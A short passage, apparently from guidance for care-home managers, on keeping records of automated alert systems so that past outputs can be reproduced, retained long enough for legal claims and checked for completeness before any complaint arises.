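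An old record is of little use if nobody can run the version of the system that produced it. A printed copy is enough for a scorecard. For a more complex model, the contract should require the supplier to keep earlier versions working or to recalculate past cases on request. The supplier may be unable to do either if the system uses a language model that its maker has withdrawn, which is one more reason to log the model's exact output.

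EU law will require operators to keep automatic logs for six months, which may be too short. In England, people generally have three years to start a personal injury claim, and the lawyers in the nH Predict case were still seeking documents more than two years after it began. Homes can't keep everyone's health data indefinitely, so they need a set period for keeping ordinary records and a way to preserve a particular record as soon as someone complains.

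A manager can test the record before there is a complaint. She could pick a night from three months ago, choose one resident with an alert and one without, and ask a senior who was off duty that night to work out from the record what the system calculated and why staff acted as they did. Anything the senior has to ask a colleague about is missing from the record.
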